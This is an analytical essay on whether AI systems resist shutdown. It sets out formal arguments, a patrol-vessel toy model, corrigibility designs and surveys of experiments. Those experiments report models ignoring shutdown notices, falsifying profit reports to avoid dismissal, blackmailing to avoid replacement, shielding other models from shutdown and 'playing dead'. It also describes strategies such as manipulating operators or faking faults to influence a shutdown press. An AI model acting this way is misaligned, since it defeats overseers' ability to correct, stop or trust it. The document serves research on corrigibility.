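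He objects to the informal argument because a machine may have many final goals. Self-preservation may help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. To predict what the machine will do, we need to know everything it values, how much weight it gives each goal, and how it settles conflicts between them. Omohundro and Bostrom do not specify these things.

In the patrol vessel example, a fairly small survival weight *s* is enough to outweigh the vessel's concern for its operator's wishes. Suppose that concern lowers the vessel's payoff by 3 if it interferes with the shutdown button. With *s* = 0, it would gain only 2.5 from interfering before this penalty, so it leaves the button alone and remains shutdownable. With *s* = 5, the gain rises to 3.75, so it interferes.

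Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who infers directly from "survival helps with most goals" that "most machines will resist shutdown". It has less force against Thornley's theorem, which starts from the machine's overall preferences, however it balances its goals to reach them. A vessel that dislikes interfering falls outside the theorem because it breaks the third assumption. Thornley anticipated this exception and gives two reasons not to rely on it.

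The machine's dislike of interfering with shutdown may be too weak. If an unusually important convoy made staying on worth 40, the vessel would gain 10 by interfering, and a penalty of 3 would not stop it. The dislike may also be too narrow. Trainers can penalise a machine for blocking a person's path to the button, but it could also build a decoy button, offer misleading arguments or get another machine to do the blocking. It may learn to avoid only the methods that its trainers penalised. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) compares such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, and favours building a machine that has no motive to resist.

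Thorstad replies that trainers need to instil this dislike only if the machine would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An existential catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a machine with such goals would have its own reasons to avoid one. This is a fair point about extinction, which a machine that valued people at all would be unlikely to overlook. The point applies less well to naval mistakes. If an autonomous vessel mistook a ferry for a warship, sinking it would appear to serve the vessel's goals, and the result would be a disaster but not an existential one.

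### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes a machine's unconditional preferences, whereas the situation that matters is one in which somebody has asked the machine to shut down. He illustrates the difference with his dog, which picks up an object on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog picked up the object because it has an unconditional preference for eating it, but it also has a conditional preference for dropping it if its owner tells it to.

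He therefore extends Thornley's model so that a person may request shutdown before the machine decides what to do about the button. A request can change the machine's choice in two ways.

First, a shutdown request suggests that something is wrong, because people seldom switch off a useful machine for no reason. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the vessel's mission if all is well and −100 if the vessel is about to attack the wrong ship. Before the request, the vessel considers such a mistake almost impossible. After the request, it puts the chance at 20 per cent, so staying on is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The vessel therefore prefers to be off, and by Thornley's theorem it will not try to prevent the button from being pressed.

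A survival weight makes the vessel less willing to accept shutdown. With these numbers, it accepts once the chance of a mistake exceeds (10 + *s*) / 110, which is about 9 per cent at *s* = 0, 14 per cent at *s* = 5 and 23 per cent at *s* = 15. A vessel with *s* = 15 would therefore resist in the example above, even though it agreed there was a one in five chance that it would attack the wrong ship.

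Second, the machine may care about respecting people's wishes. It may not mind interfering with a button that nobody plans to press, but object to doing so after someone has asked it to stop. Such a machine violates Thornley's third assumption only after the request.

The objection shows that a machine that prefers to stay on, all else being equal, may still shut down willingly when asked. This is consistent with Thornley's theorem, and whether it happens depends on what the machine believes and values at the time.

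Defenders can reply that a machine might interfere earlier, before anyone has asked it to shut down. A dog that knows it will obey the order has a reason to eat out of earshot. Soares and colleagues proved something close to this. In their model, the machine acts, the programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the machine acts again. It pursues its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button and gets a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does, so it always obeys the button. But if the reward for shutting down is too low, the machine will give something up to make a press less likely, and if the reward is too high, it will do the same to make a press more likely. It might even deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would want to stop it.

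The patrol vessel's numbers show how this works. Let c be the value that the vessel places on shutting down after a press. Suppose that influencing the operator in either direction costs its mission 1 if it stays on, and that it could raise the chance of a press to 0.9 by faking a fault. The expected values are then

leave alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c

prevent: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05c

cause: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c.

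The vessel tries to prevent a press if c is below 6.2 and to cause one if c is above about 10.2. Between those values it does not interfere, because it would gain too little to justify doing so. With c set at 8, the vessel obeys the button and leaves the decision to its operator. Adding a survival weight of 5 would move this range to between 11.2 and about 15.2. If c stayed at 8, the vessel would still shut down after a press, but it would now try to prevent one. A navy that tested only whether its vessels obeyed the button would miss this change.

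This reply is strong against a machine that obeys only because it values obeying orders once they are given, but weaker against one that treats an order as useful evidence. If the vessel would want to know that it was about to attack the wrong ship, it has a reason to make sure its operator can reach it. *The Off-Switch Game* develops this idea in a formal model. But the vessel must regard the operator's order as evidence about the thing it values. Soares and colleagues describe a machine that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because their objections would not change its estimate of how much the drugs satisfy people.

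Thorstad thinks that defenders would have to assume a machine badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them even when people state them emphatically. He accepts Thornley's point that it may be hard to build machines that always do what people want, but he writes that his dog does not always do what he wants either, and it "will not eat me". The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but people have bred dogs for obedience over thousands of years, and a dog cannot stop its owner from giving commands. A machine's preferences will depend on how people train it.

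### Goals that fit the training equally well

Researchers have used mathematics to try to predict what a machine will do without knowing its goals. In this work, a reward function assigns a number to each state an agent can reach, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) showed that in many simple environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent, the best strategy for most reward functions is to stay in operation and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that choose less than perfectly, including some that learn from experience.

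Training, however, rules out many possible reward functions, so a machine's goals are not a random draw from all of them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the result holds for the goals that remain. They call these the training-compatible goals, meaning every reward function under which the machine's behaviour in training was the best possible.

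In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach the end would earn the same reward as one that learned to reach the coin. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The same could happen with survival. If every simulated patrol failed whenever the vessel sank, "guard the strait" and "stay afloat and guard the strait" might call for the same behaviour throughout training. A navy that wanted a survival weight of zero could then end up with a vessel that had a positive one, and might not find out until the vessel's survival conflicted with its mission.

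Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained machine in a new situation, where it can either shut down or move on to other states. It never visited these other states in training, so the training data do not determine how much reward it assigns to them. The machine can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states and collect their reward repeatedly.

Suppose that a vessel can shut down or patrol one of three new areas, and that a long patrol is worth ten times the reward for a single visit. One goal that fits the training data gives a reward of 8 for shutdown and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for a single visit to each area. Under this goal, shutdown is the best choice because a long patrol yields at most 10 × 0.5 = 5. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one area makes a long patrol there worth 80 and shutdown worth at most 0.5, so the vessel stays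 on. The swapped goal fits the training data just as well, because it changes only the rewards for states that the vessel never visited in training.

The three areas allow three possible swaps, so for every goal that favours shutdown, at least three others favour staying on. If all the training-compatible goals are equally likely, the vessel avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 3/4. With n such areas, the probability is at least n/(n + 1), or 90 per cent with nine areas. This result requires the machine to care enough about later rewards for repeated visits to count, which is another way that patience works against shutdownability.

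Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely. Suppose you come across an unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Even if you have never been in this situation, the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have already learned that stealing is wrong. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a machine that has learned to honour shutdown requests in many settings may well honour one in a new setting. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related criticism of the earlier theorems that we learn little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do under most rearrangements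 of them.

This is the most successful of Thorstad's objections. Krakovna and Kramar's own list of simplifying assumptions includes that the goal is chosen at random and that no state from training can be reached from the new situation. If the possible goals are not equally likely, the 90 per cent figure no longer follows.

Defenders can still use the count of goals to show how strongly training must favour shutdown-friendly goals. Suppose there are nine areas, and nine goals that favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown. If training makes each shutdown-friendly goal nine times as likely as each of the others, the chance of resistance falls from 90 to 50 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, training would have to make each shutdown-friendly goal 891 times as likely. Good training might achieve this easily, since one lesson about obeying orders can cover many situations. But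 CoinRun shows that a machine can learn the wrong general lesson, and only tests of real models can show how often that happens with shutdown.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied smaller changes, in which a machine that does not resist shutdown moves to a setting much like the old one. For machines that pursue a known reward function almost perfectly, they proved that a small enough change usually adds no more than about one step to the time before shutdown. For systems that resemble language models, they bounded how quickly the chance of shutting down can fall as the setting changes.

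They also found an exception, which they call "playing dead". A tiny change can create a state that is almost identical to shutdown, except that the machine can leave it. A vessel might stop its engines and go silent on every channel its operator monitors while its control software kept running. The guarantee for near-perfect machines does not cover this case. It also applies only if people know which reward function the machine is pursuing, so it would not protect a navy whose vessel had learned to value staying afloat without anyone realising it.

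## What current AI models do when facing shutdown or simulated war

Chin points out that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the first widely available systems capable enough to test these arguments in detail. They can carry out long tasks without approval for each step, and a researcher can give the same model the same choice a thousand times. Some researchers tell a model in the middle of a task that it will have to shut down. Others put models in charge of rival states in a simulated nuclear crisis. In both cases, it is hard to separate any weight a model places on its own survival from everything else it learned in training.

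### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of Palisade Research, gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a message warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

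Clearer instructions greatly reduced these rates. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the prompt told it to shut down even if this interrupted its work, and to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

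Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models count against widespread resistance. He also notes that resisting did no significant harm in this test, and that nothing in it indicated a shutdown would do more than interrupt the models' work. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from a mathematics test. But a 2 per cent failure rate would matter to a navy, which could expect about ten failures in every 500 shutdown orders.

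Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported it in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They used a stricter standard, which also counted it as a failure to comply if the model first tried to save its work. Each row below gives the result of 1,000 runs.

| Situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice partway through the task | 7% |
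| Same, with an earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with shutdown given clear priority and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it and its own files would be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, over 500 runs each.

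The last row is the most informative about survival weight, because once the task is over, only a positive *s* gives a model a reason to resist. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs. If it resisted 0.3 per cent of the time, that many runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. The result does not prove that *s* is zero, because a model trained to follow instructions may do so even if it slightly prefers to stay on.

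The warning about replacement has the same limitation. Thorstad describes it as a reason for the shutdown that helped persuade the models, but the researchers added it to raise the stakes. Since clear instructions had already brought compliance to 100 per cent, a weak wish to survive might not have shown up. When Palisade told models they would never run again, the extra resistance came from models that were already resisting. Both results could come from models with a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override, or from models that have no such preference but react to dramatic wording.

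Rajamanoharan and Nanda favour a simpler explanation, that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning partly supports this. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures when the model had earlier been instructed to allow shutdown, but 89 per cent of them included this reasoning. In the discussion under the post, one of its defenders compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A critic compares it to a quiz in which someone has told you to hand over your pen if asked, and finds it strange that you would hide it.

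Another critic objects that the main point stands even if the simpler explanation is right. A model that resists because shutdown would interrupt its task is reasoning like Omohundro's chess robot, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. The post's defender replies that the source of the goal matters. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, people can add an instruction that shutdown comes first, but they could not rely on that instruction if the model carried a goal of its own from one task to the next. The test gives some reason for optimism about explicit orders, but less about situations in which nobody thought to write the order down.

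### Newer models and orders they can check

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested seven newer models in October 2026. They inserted a shutdown request at different points in records of programming work and noted how each model responded. The records came from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and from real conversations between developers and AI assistants. In most of the tests, the model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator.

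Across 63,000 such tests, resistance was much rarer than in Palisade's study. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developer conversations. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol stayed at or below 0.3 per cent throughout. The tasks and scoring differ too much from Palisade's for a comparison to show how much the models have improved.

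The signature check made a large difference to most models. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench, and its last column shows how many times each model stopped because of a false shutdown order that the researchers hid in a file or search result.

| Model | Resisted when it could check the order | Resisted when it could not | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
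| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the orders to stop that it could not check, and none of those it could. It obeyed only one false order. This looks more like caution about who gave the orders than a wish to keep running.

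Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, so doubt about the order does not explain every case. In the developer conversations, about 61 per cent of the failures came after a successful check. When models gave a reason, they often prioritised the task or wrote that they had nearly finished. When Kimi was told that it had used 95 per cent of its computing budget and had to stop, it responded that it had to fix the fault quickly before the budget ran out. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in about half of the failures.

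One of the six requests told the model that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes. This request met the least resistance on all three sets of tasks. Cancelling the task removes the need to keep running to finish it, but not any value the model places on its own survival, so the result fits the idea that models resist mainly to finish their work. The result is not decisive, because an order from a human supervisor met almost as little resistance in the developer conversations.

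Biyani and colleagues point out that a model could pass their test by manipulating its operator into never ordering a shutdown. The patrol vessel that obeyed its shutdown button but tried to keep anyone from pressing it would get a perfect score.

凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an internal OpenAI model that was working as a researcher's assistant. Before receiving any shutdown order, it learned from a conversation it read that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It left handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and, after getting the access it asked for, moved itself to the updated system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misalignment, but said that a model which prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents more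 serious. A conscientious assistant with no fear of shutdown might have done the same things, so the incident is weak evidence about *s*.

### Changing what the model stands to lose

A better test of survival weight would change only the model's own stake in the task. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked a model whether newer software should replace an existing system. The model was the existing system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other, and the performance figures were the same in both. A model that judged only by performance would give the same advice both times.

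Most models did not. When playing the existing system, they argued that a small improvement did not justify the cost of switching, but when playing the candidate, they called the same improvement a critical advantage. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better. A small positive *s* would produce this pattern, because it would tip only close decisions. But models could also have learned the bias from human writing, in which people defend their own jobs and promote themselves for new ones. The least biased model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, scored 3.5 per cent, so the bias is not inevitable in a capable model.

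In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models in charge of a fictional company's accounts and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. In the two profitable years, every report was accurate. In the three years of losses that followed, the models reported false profits in 7, 10 and 14 of 20 runs, respectively. The threat of dismissal may have caused this, but a loss also gives a model something to hide, and comparing profitable and loss-making years does not separate the two causes.

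The same researchers gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas between accepting shutdown and doing something harmful to avoid it. They asked each model for a public thought and a hidden "inner" thought. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its public thoughts and 92.7 per cent of its inner ones. The larger number isn't good evidence of the model's true preference, because asking an AI facing shutdown for its secret thoughts resembles the start of a science-fiction story, and a model trained on such stories may continue it in the usual way. Some models' rates barely changed, however, such as Claude Opus 4.1's, which rose from 1.5 to 2.9 per cent.

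Lu and colleagues then looked inside the models for a "persona vector" for self-preservation, a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the trait. The stronger the trait, the more often a model chose to survive at others' expense, and the researchers could change this behaviour by adjusting the vector. This is the closest any of these studies comes to changing *s* itself, though the vector might represent a character the model can play, that of a self-preserving machine, rather than a goal it pursues across tasks.

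In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), simulated agents were told to cross a lethal zone to reach a treasure, and several older models obeyed only a third of the time. The paper describes this as evidence of a genuine survival instinct, but an agent that expects to die on the way also expects to fail at its task, so it has a reason to stay away even if it places no value on its own survival (*s* = 0). In the same simulation, adding one sentence that called the agent a player in a game markedly changed how some models behaved.

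The discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post also quotes a 2025 Anthropic report in which most of the models tested used blackmail to avoid being replaced, even without an assigned goal. Anthropic could not say how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes two studies with different results. Google DeepMind found that models almost never schemed or sabotaged anything to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, which real business prompts seldom do. Dawn Song and colleagues did not stress any goal, but Gemini 3 Flash still blocked the shutdown of another model it had worked well with. Valuing its own survival does not explain why a model would protect another one, unless it treats both as parts of the same agent. It seems at least as likely that the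 model was imitating human loyalty.

Some models also say that they dislike being retired. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for a group that campaigns on this issue, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models express a strong aversion to retirement and newer ones a weaker one. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. They may instead have learned to talk differently about themselves, and neither explanation shows what they would do to avoid shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tested a small model's choice between the words "keep" and "stop", similarly notes that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a motive to survive.

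Efforts to finish the task and uncertainty about instructions explain most of the resistance to shutdown in tests that interrupt a real task. The main evidence for a separate preference for survival comes from the role-reversal test and the persona vector. These results make it plausible that some models give their own survival a small weight, but imitation could produce both.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

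In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the model intended.

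At least one model used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, one threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. Ellsberg's formula would lead us to expect it there, but this is only one case.

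Threats of destruction seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18 per cent of moves at or above tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing badly.

The rules of the game, rather than the models' lack of fear, may explain why threats did not deter them. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear attacks weakened a state's forces, but the game had no separate penalty for dead citizens or ruined cities. A model that backed down would probably lose territory. The outcome also did not affect whether the model itself would keep running, so placing a high value on its own survival would have given it no reason to be more careful.

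GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had taught the model restraint, and that this restraint gave way when waiting meant certain defeat. In Ellsberg's terms, such a deadline lowers W, the value of continued peace, and with it the critical risk. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

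The models also differed under the same rules. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played one scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. None of these players was in personal danger, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) found far less nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 escalation scenarios, with five options each time. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

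Payne's results differ partly because he counted games rather than single decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of the games would include it. That is half the rate he found, and the remaining difference may reflect his deadlines, his scoring or an opponent that fought back.

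Jensen and colleagues also tested whether danger changes the advice. In some versions, they added a sentence saying the crisis threatened the state's survival, then one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The combined rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. The threat to survival may have encouraged escalation rather than caution in DeepSeek, GPT and GLM. But the two sentences always appeared together, so the mention of a nuclear strike could have caused the whole increase.

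Which country the models advised made a larger difference than the added sentences. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. In a smaller set of answers with fuller explanations, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models were drawing on what people have written about these countries, which may be sensible for an adviser. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Imitation of human writing could easily produce such a difference, but a fixed survival weight would not change with the language of the prompt.

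None of these crisis simulations varied the model's own stake in surviving. Payne varied the scenario and the opponent, and Jensen and colleagues varied the danger to the state. Lu and colleagues' method for adjusting the self-preservation trait would make such a test possible. But the model would also have to believe that defeat would end its own operation. This may be hard to achieve, since Gemini often questioned whether a shutdown notice in a mathematics test was part of the puzzle.

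## Designs that remove the preference for staying switched on

In tests of language models, most resistance to shutdown came from models that were trying to finish a task. Setting the survival weight to zero would therefore leave much of that resistance in place, and researchers have proposed several ways to remove the other reasons to resist. They designed these proposals with shutdown by operators in mind, however, and a vessel that has no reason to resist its operator may also have no reason to avoid an enemy's torpedo.

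### Uncertainty about the goal

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, describes a machine that is designed to do what its operator values but is uncertain what that is. The machine moves first. It can act without consulting the operator, or it can announce the action and wait for the operator to allow it or switch the machine off. It can also switch itself off, for a payoff of zero.

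Suppose a patrol vessel is deciding whether to chase a foreign survey ship out of the channel. Because it has incomplete information about how its operator weighs a clear channel against a diplomatic quarrel, it assigns a 60 per cent chance to the chase being worth +10 to the operator and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the vessel waits, and the operator always decides correctly, the operator will allow a good chase and shut the vessel down before a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the vessel has a reason to keep its off-switch working.

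The paper proves that, for any such choice, if the operator always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. Waiting lets the machine use the operator's decision as information about what the operator wants.

Real operators make mistakes. If this one blocks a fifth of good actions and allows a fifth of bad ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than acting at once or switching off. The result changes as the vessel becomes more confident.

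| Vessel's confidence that the chase is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect operator | Wait for an operator who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

At 90 per cent, the vessel slightly prefers to bypass the fallible operator, and at 100 per cent it clearly does. Sometimes people would want this. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off. But a vessel that learns from years of patrols will become surer of what its operator wants, so it will have less reason to defer, even though it may be wrong about what the operator wants. The design therefore works best if the machine stays about as uncertain as it should be, and the paper does not show how to train such a machine.

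A survival weight weakens the incentive to wait. If the vessel adds *s* to the value of every outcome in which it stays on, acting at once is worth −2 + *s* and waiting for a perfect operator is worth 6 + 0.6*s*. Once *s* exceeds 20, the vessel goes ahead with a chase that it expects to do more harm than good, to avoid the risk of being switched off. With the operator who errs a fifth of the time, the threshold is about 12.

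Unlike a shutdown order, an enemy's attack carries no information about what the operator wants. The paper likewise distinguishes a person who presses the switch from a bolt of lightning. If the operator's choice were as random as lightning, the vessel would do no better by waiting for it than by choosing the better of acting and switching off itself. A rival fires its torpedo whether or not the chase would have pleased the vessel's operator, so the torpedo gives the vessel no reason to think it ought to switch off. The vessel would turn away if it were needed later in its mission, and a threat to sink it would deter it about as well as it would deter any other vessel with *s* = 0. The vessel would therefore still defend itself under this design, provided that it can tell its operator's order from an enemy's forgery.

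But waiting for the operator takes time and requires a working radio. If a missile will arrive before the operator can answer, or if the rival has jammed the link, the vessel has to choose between acting and doing nothing. It would give up the chase at 60 per cent confidence and go ahead at 90 per cent. A vessel built on this principle is therefore most likely to act on its own judgement in the middle of a fight, when a mistake could do the most damage.

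### Compensation for being switched off

Another approach leaves the machine's goal unchanged and compensates it for the reward it loses by shutting down, but the right amount of compensation is hard to set. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020, revised from a 2019 paper) shows this with a simulated car factory run by a machine. The machine receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The public gradually turns against petrol cars and, without lobbying, presses a button after six time steps. From then on, each petrol car reduces the machine's reward by 2. The machine obeys the button, but it can also build nine cars instead of ten in a time step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

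The machine lobbied to delay the button press whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars made after the press. At 1.5 the machine still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The lobbying stopped only at exactly 2, where an electric car after the press was worth as much as a petrol car before it. People would have to choose that reward before switching the machine on, because otherwise the machine could lobby over the choice too.

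Holtman credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the solution to this problem, in which the machine calculates the payment at the moment of the press as the value of staying on minus the value of being off. For the patrol vessel, staying on was worth 10 and being off was worth 0, so a press brings a payment of 10. Suppose the vessel could spend 1 to make a press less likely. Staying on would then be worth 9, and the payment after a press would also be 9. The vessel gets 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it interferes, whatever the chance of a press. If the mission becomes more valuable an hour later, the payment rises with it, whereas a fixed reward for shutting down could only work within a certain range.

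Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button. Besides being shutdownable and pursuing its normal goal, the machine should build other machines only if they obey the button too. They proved that the designs they examined failed the requirement about other machines. Holtman designed a layer that can be added to any machine that maximises expected utility, and proved that this version meets all five requirements. The machine also has a reason to protect the main parts of the layer. Holtman reports that his later work found a case in which a machine meets every requirement but is still less open to correction than people would like.

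Because this compensation gives the vessel the full value of carrying on whether or not anyone presses the button, the vessel plans as though nobody ever will. Suppose it is towing a long sonar cable and knows that its operator will probably switch it off at six. Reeling in the cable beforehand would take an hour away from the patrol. If the vessel instead leaves the cable drifting across a shipping lane, the compensation covers that loss too, so it has no reason to prepare. Designers would have to require such preparations separately.

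This design offers a more promising response to an enemy than any of the others. The vessel receives the compensating reward when its operator shuts it down, but not when a torpedo sinks it. With a survival weight of 15, it would still keep out of the channel once its chance of sinking passed 16 per cent. Staying on would now be worth 25, but the reward for being switched off would be worth the same, so the vessel would still have no reason to resist its operator. In principle, then, a vessel could be deterred by an enemy while remaining indifferent to shutdown. However, it may still fire first to save itself when vulnerable, which is the main drawback of valuing survival.

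The reward for being switched off has to fall as the danger to the vessel rises. Suppose the vessel estimates a 40 per cent chance that a rival will sink it within the hour. Staying on is then worth only 0.6 × 25 = 15. If the reward stays at 25, the vessel gains 10 by getting itself switched off, and might fake a fault mid-battle to do so. If it recalculates the reward as 15, it gains nothing by being switched off. That calculation depends on the vessel's own estimate of the danger, which may be poor.

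Holtman's proof also assumes what he calls a non-hostile universe, a condition that matters a great deal for a warship. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety layer, and he leaves open how to make a machine fail gracefully after a successful attack. A missile might wreck the computer that runs the safety layer but leave the guns and the mission software running. His simulations used a machine that already knew everything about a very small world, so they illustrate the proof but don't show that anyone could train a real system this way.

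### No preference between a long life and a short one

Thornley found that a useful machine will usually prefer either a long life or a short one, but this result assumes that the machine can compare any two possible lives. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training machines to have gaps in their preferences instead.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. A machine prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. People often lack a preference between two options, even after one of them is improved. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley wants machines to treat lives of different lengths the way this person treats pistachio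 and mint. A machine that satisfies his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad either is. A trajectory is one possible life of the machine from start to shutdown.

Thornley argues that such a machine would not choose at random when its operator tried to switch it off, though it may sound as if it would, because a competent machine never faces a choice between one definite length of life and another. Whatever it does, it might stop in the next minute or run for years, so its actions only change how likely each length is. He proves that, under some further conditions that he expects competent machines to meet, POST leads to neutrality, which means that the machine never gives up anything it values to make one length of life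 more likely than another.

He illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more, for an expected total of 1.2. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90 per cent chance of making the later two, for an expected total of 1.8. An ordinary maximiser therefore resists. A neutral machine compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip rather than none in a short life, and three rather than two in a long life, so it always allows shutdown, even though nobody wanted it to have its paperclip goal.

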